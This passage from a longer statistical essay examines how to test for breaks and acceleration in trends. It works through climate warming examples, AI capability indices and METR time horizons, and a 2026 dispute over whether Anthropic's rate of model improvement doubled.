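Many analysts instead use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which applies a penalty of ln(n) for each extra parameter, where n is the number of observations. They accept a bend only if it improves the fit by more than the total penalty. With 18 models, that penalty is 2 × ln(18) = 5.8, because a bend adds a slope and a date. This corresponds to a |T| of about 2.4. Andrews' 10% threshold is higher, at 7.12, or a |T| of 2.7, so by that standard analysts using the BIC would accept a false break more than 10% of the time.

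The date of a real break is also uncertain. It lies where the two fitted lines cross, and its standard error is roughly

(2σ / |d|) × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of scores before and after the break. Suppose there are nine scores on each side, the noise is 1.5 points and the slope rises by 7 points a year. The standard error is then 0.2 years, so the 95% interval covers almost ten months. If the slope rises by only 3.5 points a year, the interval is twice as wide.

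### The disputed pause and surge in global warming

Climate scientists have debated for years whether the rate of warming has changed. Between about 1998 and 2012, global temperatures seemed to rise more slowly, a period known as the "hiatus". Later tests showed that this slowdown was not unusual given normal year-to-year variation. Even a test that treated 1998 as the known date of the change could not distinguish the trends before and after it. After the record heat of 2023, the debate shifted to whether warming had accelerated.

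In *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) tested four global temperature records up to 2023 for changes in the warming rate. In their main models, the rate rose in the 1960s or early 1970s in each record and did not change after that. In HadCRUT, a British record, the best candidate for a later break was 2012. The rate was 53% higher after 2012 than before it, rising from 0.019 °C to 0.029 °C a year, but T was only 1.53.

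For a date chosen in advance, the threshold for |T| would be 2.01. To account for the search, Beaulieu and colleagues simulated 100,000 series with a steady trend and the same persistence as the real data. The largest |T| exceeded 3.11 in 5% of them. To reach that threshold, the warming rate after 2012 would have needed to more than double, to 0.039 °C a year.

Beaulieu and colleagues also fitted a model that assumed independent errors and let the line jump as well as bend. They found several breaks after 1970, including a surge from 2012, but the model's errors were strongly correlated, so the independence assumption was false.

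Failing to detect a surge doesn't show that there was none, so the researchers calculated how large one would have to be to be detectable. A surge that began in 2015 would have had to raise the warming rate by 133% to be detectable in 2024. If the record continues to 2040, an increase of about 40% after 2012 would be detectable. Lancaster University's *Global warming is happening, but not statistically ‘surging,’ new study finds* quotes co-author Rebecca Killick, who offers these thresholds as a benchmark for future claims of a surge or a hiatus.

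In March 2026, Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf reported a significant acceleration in global warming after subtracting the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers their methods generally sound but notes that the unadjusted temperatures still show no detectable acceleration. The adjustment removes noise, which makes a change easier to find, but the tests don't account for the adjustment's uncertainty. Lenssen adds that trustworthy forecasts require a physical cause, which Foster and Rahmstorf don't investigate. Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, told Live Science that he was still unsure whether warming had accelerated (*The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*).

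By these standards, anyone claiming that AI progress has accelerated should allow for persistence and for the search over dates, and state the smallest change the data could reveal. The cause is a separate question. AI series are much shorter than climate records, with 18 record-setting models in the ECI up to June 2026 against 54 yearly temperatures since 1970. But the AI trend is far stronger relative to the noise. In HadCRUT, the standard deviation of the noise equals about five years of warming, while noise of 1.5 ECI points equals about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year. So a doubled rate can show up much sooner in AI data, if the noise really is that small.

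### A jump or a faster rate

Beaulieu and colleagues consider a line without jumps more realistic for global temperature. AI scores can jump when developers adopt a new training method, so the analyst needs a second term:

y(t) = a + b × t + J × [1 after τ, 0 before] + d × max(0, t − τ) + noise.

J is the size of the level shift and d is the change in slope. With one score after the break, J and d are indistinguishable, because either can account for the whole gain. With two or three scores, noise can easily hide the difference.

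Suppose scores rise by 7 points a year until the rate doubles to 14. A new model comes out every three months, and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. To make the test as easy as possible, suppose the analyst also knows the old trend, the noise level and the date of the break exactly. The table shows how often a 5% test would detect the faster rate:

| Models after the break | Months of data | Test that assumes no jump | Test that allows a jump |
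|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 21% | impossible |
| 2 | 6 | 74% | 13% |
| 3 | 9 | 99% | 38% |
| 4 | 12 | nearly 100% | 74% |
| 5 | 15 | nearly 100% | 96% |

The test that assumes no jump detects the change much sooner, but it also registers a jump as a faster rate. If a new method adds 3.5 points once and the rate stays at 7 points a year, that test shows, on average, a false increase of 8.4 points a year after two models, with a T of 3.1. After four models, the false increase shrinks to 4.7 points a year but becomes more statistically significant, with a T of 4.3.

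The test that allows a jump avoids this error, but in the example it needs more than a year of quarterly releases, and longer if the analyst also has to estimate the old trend and the date of the break. A simple check is to refit the line without the first one or two models after the break and see whether the extra growth depends on them.

### How often a steady trend sets off an alarm

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test whether their capability index could reveal an acceleration soon after it began. They generated models with known abilities and benchmarks with known difficulties, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and estimated the abilities from those scores. They then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models, choosing the bend date that gave the best fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the bend exceeded the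 earlier slope by a set factor.

When all models had accelerated and noise was moderate, the method detected a doubled rate of progress within two to three months. Increasing the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Surprisingly, a fourfold rate took only slightly less time to detect than a doubled one.

The method's speed came with frequent false positives. When the rate of progress stayed constant, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the observation period.

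One reason is that a slope measured over a few months is very uncertain, and the method compares two slopes without calculating an error for either. Suppose five frontier models are released at even intervals over three months, ability grows steadily by 0.55 units a year, and each ability estimate has a standard error of 0.1 units. The standard error of the slope is then about 0.5 units a year. Even if the date were fixed in advance, the measured slope would be at least twice the true one about 14% of the time. Searching for the most favourable date makes this more likely.

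An alarm is therefore weak evidence of a real acceleration. Even if the method never missed one, a false-alarm rate of 38% means that an alarm multiplies the odds of an acceleration by only 1/0.38 = 2.6, which would raise a prior probability of 20% to 40%. With a false-alarm rate of 14%, the same prior would rise to 64%. Ho and colleagues describe the method as fairly ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations for closer study.

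On the real scores, they found a break in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the factor of 2 they required, so their method did not detect an acceleration. But the difference between 1.95 and 2 is too small to matter, and the estimate is better read as a near doubling with a large error.

Epoch AI also found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and estimated that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% starting in October 2024. Both estimates show an acceleration in 2024, but the one for ECI is six months earlier and more than twice as large.

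Whether the ECI's break would pass a stricter test depends on the noise. For a bend in the middle of n evenly spaced scores over L years, the standard error of the change in slope is about

13.9 × σ / (L × √n).

With 18 scores over four years and noise of 1.5 points, the standard error of the estimated change in slope is 1.2 points a year. If progress accelerates by 90%, to 14 points a year, the slope rises by 6.6 points a year. T, the change divided by its standard error, is then about 5.4, well above the significance threshold of about 3. A correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring deviations would lower T to 3.5. With both that correlation and twice the noise, T would be 1.8 and the break would no longer be significant.

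The real series is also less balanced than this example. In Epoch AI's table, only three models set ECI records from March 2023 to 9 April 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-4 Turbo. A line through them rises by 1.1 points a year. Adding GPT-3.5, from March 2022, raises the slope to 3.8 points a year. GPT-4 was so far ahead of its rivals that a series beginning with it starts with a slow year, which makes the later acceleration look larger.

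### Eight curves on four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which of eight curves best predicted scores that it had not used to fit them. The simplest was a single straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third could bend once if the BIC favoured it. The other five curved upwards at different speeds, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

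Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cut-off date, measured the error in its predictions of later scores, then moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the error over the six months after each cut-off. Extra parameters always improve the fit to past data, but under this criterion they improve a curve's result only if they make its forecasts more accurate.

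Across the three metrics that showed evidence of acceleration (the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, so the fit includes both a level shift and a slope change. On any one metric, several accelerating curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

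The comparison is a limited test of whether a break occurred. The first cut-off for the ECI was June 2024, two months after the estimated break, so the forecasts mostly tested how well each curve described progress after the break. Successive forecasts also share much of their data, so their errors are not independent. Epoch AI calls its method for comparing the curves approximate rather than a formal statistical test. The split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is also easier to propose in hindsight, and cross-validation doesn't correct for choosing a candidate curve after seeing the data.

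The split doesn't show what caused the change either. Within a few months, developers used more computation per answer, relied more on RL in post-training, and released models that reason in writing before they answer. Each of these could have contributed.

A single straight line gave the best predictions for the fourth metric, an index based on WeirdML. Models have only five attempts to submit working code for each WeirdML task and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on these conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change. By the formula above, halving both the length of a series and the number of scores makes the standard error of a slope change 2.8 times as large.

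The three metrics that accelerated mainly cover programming and mathematics, where developers have specifically tried to improve their models. A computer can also check most answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

### Doubling times and the choice of start date

METR's doubling times show how much an estimated rate can depend on where the analyst starts. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave these results for the 50% horizon:

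| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

If the horizon had grown at a constant rate, the three doubling times would agree within their errors. The pattern fits either a single break in 2023 or 2024 or a gradual acceleration, in which the doubling time keeps shortening as the start date moves later. The later windows contain fewer models, so their estimates are less certain. An analyst who chooses the window after seeing the results has the same problem as one who searches for the best breakpoint.

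Some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On the older suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so the new suite made progress look 22% faster. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR says the new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of the newest models. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. The January figures predate the March correction, which made the trend less steep.

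*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, puts the doubling time for models from 2025 alone at about three months. It notes that METR based its first suggestion of an acceleration on only six models. It predicts that the faster rate will be temporary, because developers can't keep increasing RL so quickly once it takes up a sizable part of their computing budget.

A commenter on the post saw a different pattern in the 80% horizon, which seemed to stall after GPT-4, rise quickly as developers expanded RL, and return to its earlier slope at a higher level after o3. That would be a level shift spread over several releases. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the gap between their logarithms can widen only if the curve becomes shallower. METR had already found that occasional failures on easy tasks made the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 shallower and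 raised the model's 50% horizon. An acceleration that appears only at 50% could therefore partly reflect how reliably models solve short tasks.

The estimated date of the break also depends on which models the analyst includes. In one exercise with METR's data, an analyst removed a random fifth of the record-setting models several thousand times and searched for the best breakpoint each time. The results, in decimal years, were:

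| Percentile | Breakpoint |
|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 |
| 25th | 2024.14 |
| 50th | 2024.31 |
| 75th | 2024.35 |
| 95th | 2024.36 |

Half of the estimates fall within about two and a half months in early 2024, but the middle 90% span 16 months. Even this spread is probably too narrow, because each trial keeps four fifths of the models, which makes the results more alike than results from new data would be. The standard correction for a well-behaved estimate multiplies the spread by √(0.8/0.2) = 2, but breakpoints are not that well behaved, so the factor is only a rough guide. The spread also leaves out any error in METR's horizons, which the exercise treats as exact.

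This uncertainty makes it hard to infer a cause from the date. The 95th percentile, May 2024, is before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Taken literally, this rules out publicly released reasoning models as the start of the acceleration. But the wider spread makes a break in September less surprising, and developers may have used similar training methods in earlier models. Dividing the models by type, as Epoch AI did, avoids estimating a date but requires deciding which models count as reasoning models.

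### Growth curves that fit equally well

Progress can also accelerate gradually, without a break in the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a Bayesian item response model, which estimates a probability distribution for each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty. It models ability over time as a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law or an S-shaped curve that levels off. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

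All four curves fitted about equally well. A score for how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and the predicted success rates matched the real ones almost equally well. The forecasts were very different:

| Growth curve | Average date for a one-month horizon | Average date for a 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
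| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The S-shaped curve almost never reached either level. The analysis also tried a curve that grows to infinity on a finite date, but the data hardly changed the analysis's initial assumption about that date. Each interval is too narrow, because the analysis treats METR's estimates of human working time as exact.

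Two curves can fit past data almost equally well and still give very different forecasts. Suppose the growth rate of the time horizon rises steadily from 2.5 to 3.5 doublings a year over two years. The best-fitting straight line grows by 3 doublings a year and is never more than 0.17 doublings from the true curve, a difference of 12% in the horizon. The uncertainty interval for a single model can span several doublings, so a difference this small is very hard to detect. But if both curves continue for another three years, the true horizon will be 15 times the straight line's value.

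The main analysis used only the newer task suite, whose data begin around the time of the suspected break. It therefore tests whether growth has sped up within the recent period, but provides little evidence on whether a break occurred in 2024. A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. With the older data added, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although no single smooth curve captured the visible bend well. The analysis did not fit a line with a breakpoint, so it does not show whether one would have fitted better.

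## Has Anthropic's rate of progress doubled?

A 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models shows how hard it is to apply such tests when there are few scores and a jump can be mistaken for a faster rate. The dispute began in April, when Anthropic reported that its models' scores on the AECI, its own capability index, were rising faster than before. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025.

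### One new model and two breakpoints

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report published with the model, Anthropic fitted a line with one bend to its AECI scores. It tried two dates for the bend:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

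The old slope is almost the same in both fits, but moving the breakpoint by less than three months more than doubles the new slope. Most of the difference comes from Mythos Preview, which came out about two months after Opus 4.6. Over two months, a slope of 67.4 points a year adds 11.2 points, while the old trend would have added 2.6. If the fitted line passes close to Mythos Preview's score, that score is roughly 8.6 points above the old trend.

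With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the line has to rise those 8.6 points in about four and a half months, which would add 23 points a year to the slope. Anthropic's fit added only 13.3 points a year, presumably because the line also had to pass near Opus 4.6, which was closer to the old trend.

Each point of error in Mythos Preview's score changes the slope after Opus 4.6 by about 6 points a year, so if the score was 3 points too high, the ratio of 4.28 should have been about 3.1. In April there were also no later models to compare, so a one-off jump looked the same as a faster rate.

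### Possible explanations in April

The high score could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have caught up on skills that the index weights heavily. Mythos Preview also belonged to a new product tier above Opus. An unusually large training run could have brought forward gains that Anthropic would otherwise have made later in the year, or raised its models to a higher level from which they improved at the old rate. The remaining possibility was a lasting increase in Anthropic's rate of progress.

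These explanations predict different scores for later models. The table assumes that Mythos Preview was 8.6 points above an old trend of 15.6 points a year, and gives the expected score of Anthropic's best new model relative to Mythos Preview:

| Explanation | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fluke, then a return to the old trend | −0.8 | +7.0 |
| Gains brought forward, then a wait for the old trend to catch up | 0 | +7.0 |
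| Lasting level shift, then the old rate | +7.8 | +15.6 |
| Slope of 28.8 points a year since Opus 4.5 | +10.8 | +25.2 |

Steady gains over Mythos Preview by October 2026 would therefore rule out the first two explanations. But the last two differ by only 3 points by then, twice the 1.5 points of noise assumed earlier for a single ECI score, so six months of new models could easily fail to distinguish a lasting jump from a near doubling of the rate.

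### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computation used to train models, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main results at length. Since October 2025, AECI scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

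METR's more subjective estimate was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the interval because it also covers doubts about whether the AECI measures the right thing. Most of the staff on the project held this view, but considerable disagreement remained, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text. METR had considered a clear acceleration unlikely beforehand, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute.

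The April fit with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 held up well. It gave a slope of 28.8 points a year, and the trend line on METR's chart rises by about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026). With the other fit's slope of 67.4 points a year, Anthropic would have gained more than 30 points in the six months after Mythos Preview, so the later models are strong evidence against that fit.

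METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a standard error of about ln(2.8/1.5)/3.92 = 0.16 on a logarithmic scale, so the ratio of 1.9 is roughly four standard errors above 1. That is significant even if METR found the breakpoint by searching, which raises the threshold to about three standard errors. But if METR assumed independent deviations when calculating the interval, a correlation of 0.6 between neighbouring scores would reduce the four standard errors to about 2.6, the same proportional reduction as in the ECI example. The change would then be significant only if METR had fixed the date in advance.

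### How unreleased models changed the picture

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's explanation that the two estimates differ because METR's included models Anthropic had not yet released.

As thezvi notes, with public models alone one could still argue that scores jumped at Mythos Preview and otherwise rose at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder. If scores had only jumped, by 8.6 points, later models would stay that far above the old trend. If scores have instead risen by 28.8 points a year since Opus 4.5, the gap would reach 11.6 points by October 2026 and keep growing. The newest models are the most informative about this gap and also have the most leverage on the fitted slope.

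However, some of the extra scores may add little information. Two of the unreleased models on METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, share their dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay thinks each pair consists of two checkpoints of one pretrained model. If so, a fit that treats the two scores in a pair as independent will give too narrow an interval.

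Mixing release dates with training dates can also inflate the slope. Suppose Anthropic usually releases a model two months after training it, and an analyst plots public models at release but the newest internal model at the end of training. A gain of 29 points that seems to take 12 months would take 14 if the analyst used release dates throughout. The slope would fall from 29 to 24.9 points a year, and the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.6. An analyst who adds internal models to a public series has to use the same kind of date for both.

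### A jump and a faster rate together

METR's fit changes slope in October 2025, around the release of Opus 4.5. But scores could have both jumped at Mythos Preview and started to rise faster. To test this, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with other trend lines. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. When the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use the model, the ratio was 1.69.

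In these informal fits to a published chart, allowing for the jump lowers the ratio from 1.9 to between 1.63 and 1.69, which removes about a quarter to a third of the apparent increase in the rate. dprkay concludes that METR is probably right about the current rate, but that the acceleration was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026.

Following a single product line doesn't show whether the rate doubled either. In dprkay's fit without the Mythos models, Opus scores rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points for the Mythos line. The smaller Opus models would soon overtake Mythos at those rates, so at least one of the rates is unlikely to last. Distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, may explain the faster Opus gains. It could have helped Opus catch up with Mythos without any change in how fast Anthropic's best models improve.

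### A slow baseline

The ratio also depends on the old rate. With the current slope fixed at 29 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 implies an old rate of about 15.3. If the earlier period was unusually slow and Anthropic's normal pace was 20 points a year, the ratio to that pace would be 1.45. A normal pace of 22 points would lower it to METR's lower figure of 1.3.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun that year, gives a reason to suspect a slow baseline. The industry-wide acceleration of 2024 came from OpenAI's models and was not visible in Anthropic's. Anthropic's own acceleration came in late 2025, and it appears in the ordinary ECI too, without any internal models. On this account, each company doubled its rate once, at different times. Anthropic's baseline would then be the pace of a developer that had not yet made full use of RL for reasoning.

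A frontier that combines several companies' results can also accelerate when no single company does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in AI companies' revenue. Combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing roughly 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic roughly 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased. Fitting a trend to Anthropic's models alone avoids this problem, but an unusual starting period can still distort the result.

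According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR says its estimate could be too high, partly because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. It also says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. These caveats don't remove the measured change, but they weaken the inference that the doubled rate is unprecedented.

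### Tasks that are easy to check

The AECI focuses on tasks with verifiable answers, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. According to the German text, it is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader work. The bias could be in either direction, because METR also saw signs that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in practical effects.

Naam makes a stronger form of this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's horizons predicted. This suggests that a doubling on benchmarks need not mean a doubling in everyday research work. But Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which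 has not published comparable figures, so the comparison can't show how fast Anthropic's models improved on such work.

The index could also make progress look steadier than it is. dprkay suggests that AECI scores may tend to form straight lines, because researchers design new benchmarks in response to new models and developers train models with benchmarks in mind. The error bars on individual scores are also large, and dprkay doesn't rule out that the bend is noise that happens to match what people already expected.

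### Redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

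Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought the size of AI's contribution was hard to determine.

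Anthropic's earlier estimates lend METR's figure some support. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research substantially but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in a private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, considered it more likely too high than too low, and added that the company might plausibly exceed a factor of 2 overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Both METR and Anthropic used the company's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

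The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's policy ties a threshold to a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmark scores alone can't show whether the true ratio is above or below 2.

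McCandlish promised a report in the following weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy. Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this partly on expected future models, so the declaration is not a second measurement of the same slope.

### What caused the acceleration

A doubled rate could have many causes, and most of the evidence about them is irrelevant to how large the change was. METR was most confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. Capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so it rises at a steady rate when compute grows by the same factor every year. For compute to make capability rise faster, that factor would have to increase.

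Suppose compute had been growing fourfold each year and accounted for half of the old rate of progress. For compute alone to double the total rate, its contribution would have to triple, which would require compute to grow by a factor of 4³ = 64 a year. METR had access to Anthropic's compute records and would very likely have noticed such a change.

This argument does not rule out a jump. dprkay suggests that METR may have meant only that faster compute growth did not cause the change in slope. In that case, an unusually large training run could still explain part of Mythos Preview's lead. Alternatively, Mythos Preview may have used as much compute as the trend predicted, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used much less. Outsiders can't tell which is right without the compute figures for each model.

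METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Infobae reports METR's estimate of that share as about 80%, with great uncertainty. If contributions add up, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old rate, and Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.18 times the old rate without it. Staff told METR that the help came mainly from AI assistants and that AI had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

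Staff surveys are poor evidence, though they suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is twice the figure The Indian Express gives for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

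Counts of finished work avoid the problems of self-reporting but require other assumptions. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied standard economic models to this increase and found in every case that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. The estimate is also Kwa's personal view, and others at METR disagree. Even if the estimate is right, the rate of progress may not have doubled, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

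nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents caused the break at all. Nobody attributed OpenAI's similar break in 2024 to agents, which were not yet good enough, so Anthropic's could simply be the same gain from reasoning RL, arriving later. METR's position partly allows for this, since it gives AI the larger role only in the current acceleration and not in the break of late 2025. At least one Anthropic researcher preferred another explanation too. In a remark that dprkay quotes from METR's report, the researcher favours a "non-AI factor" that Anthropic redacted.

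### What later models could settle

The next year of scores should give a better estimate of the slope than the first six months after Mythos Preview did. If the old rate was 15.3 points a year, a pure jump predicts a gain of about 15 points from October 2026 to October 2027. A jump combined with dprkay's ratio of 1.63 predicts 25, and METR's fit predicts 29. With a new model every three months and independent noise of 1.5 points, a slope fitted to that year would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. A pure jump would be easy to recognise, but the other two predictions would differ by only about two standard errors.

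Analysts could make the comparison cleaner by fixing the list of benchmarks in advance and dating all models by the end of training. They would also need to analyse Opus and Mythos models separately, since a new, larger tier can cause another jump. A return to the old trend for one release would be weak evidence, but scores that stayed a constant distance above it over several releases would suggest a level shift.

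A measure that doesn't depend on benchmark tasks would also help. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that in late November 2026 OpenAI published how its pretraining perplexity had improved over time and proposed it as a way to track the pace of development. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower values are better. A similar series from Anthropic, measured on the same text throughout, could show whether pretraining jumped with Mythos Preview or began to improve faster. It would miss gains from RL, which may be a large part of the dispute.

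Other companies' results could help identify the cause. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that the company's heaviest AI users among its researchers doubled their spending on AI between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day. If AI assistance drives the acceleration, OpenAI's models should eventually show a second break too. If Anthropic was only catching up on RL, OpenAI's rate should stay roughly the same, and Anthropic's should fall once it can no longer expand RL so quickly. *METR Time Horizons* expected that slowdown in RL expansion to happen in 2026 or 2027.

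A fall in the slope would be harder to interpret if Anthropic slowed down on purpose. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve model capabilities more slowly. If Anthropic did so, its models' scores could go back to rising at the old rate even though the faster rate had been real and its causes remained.
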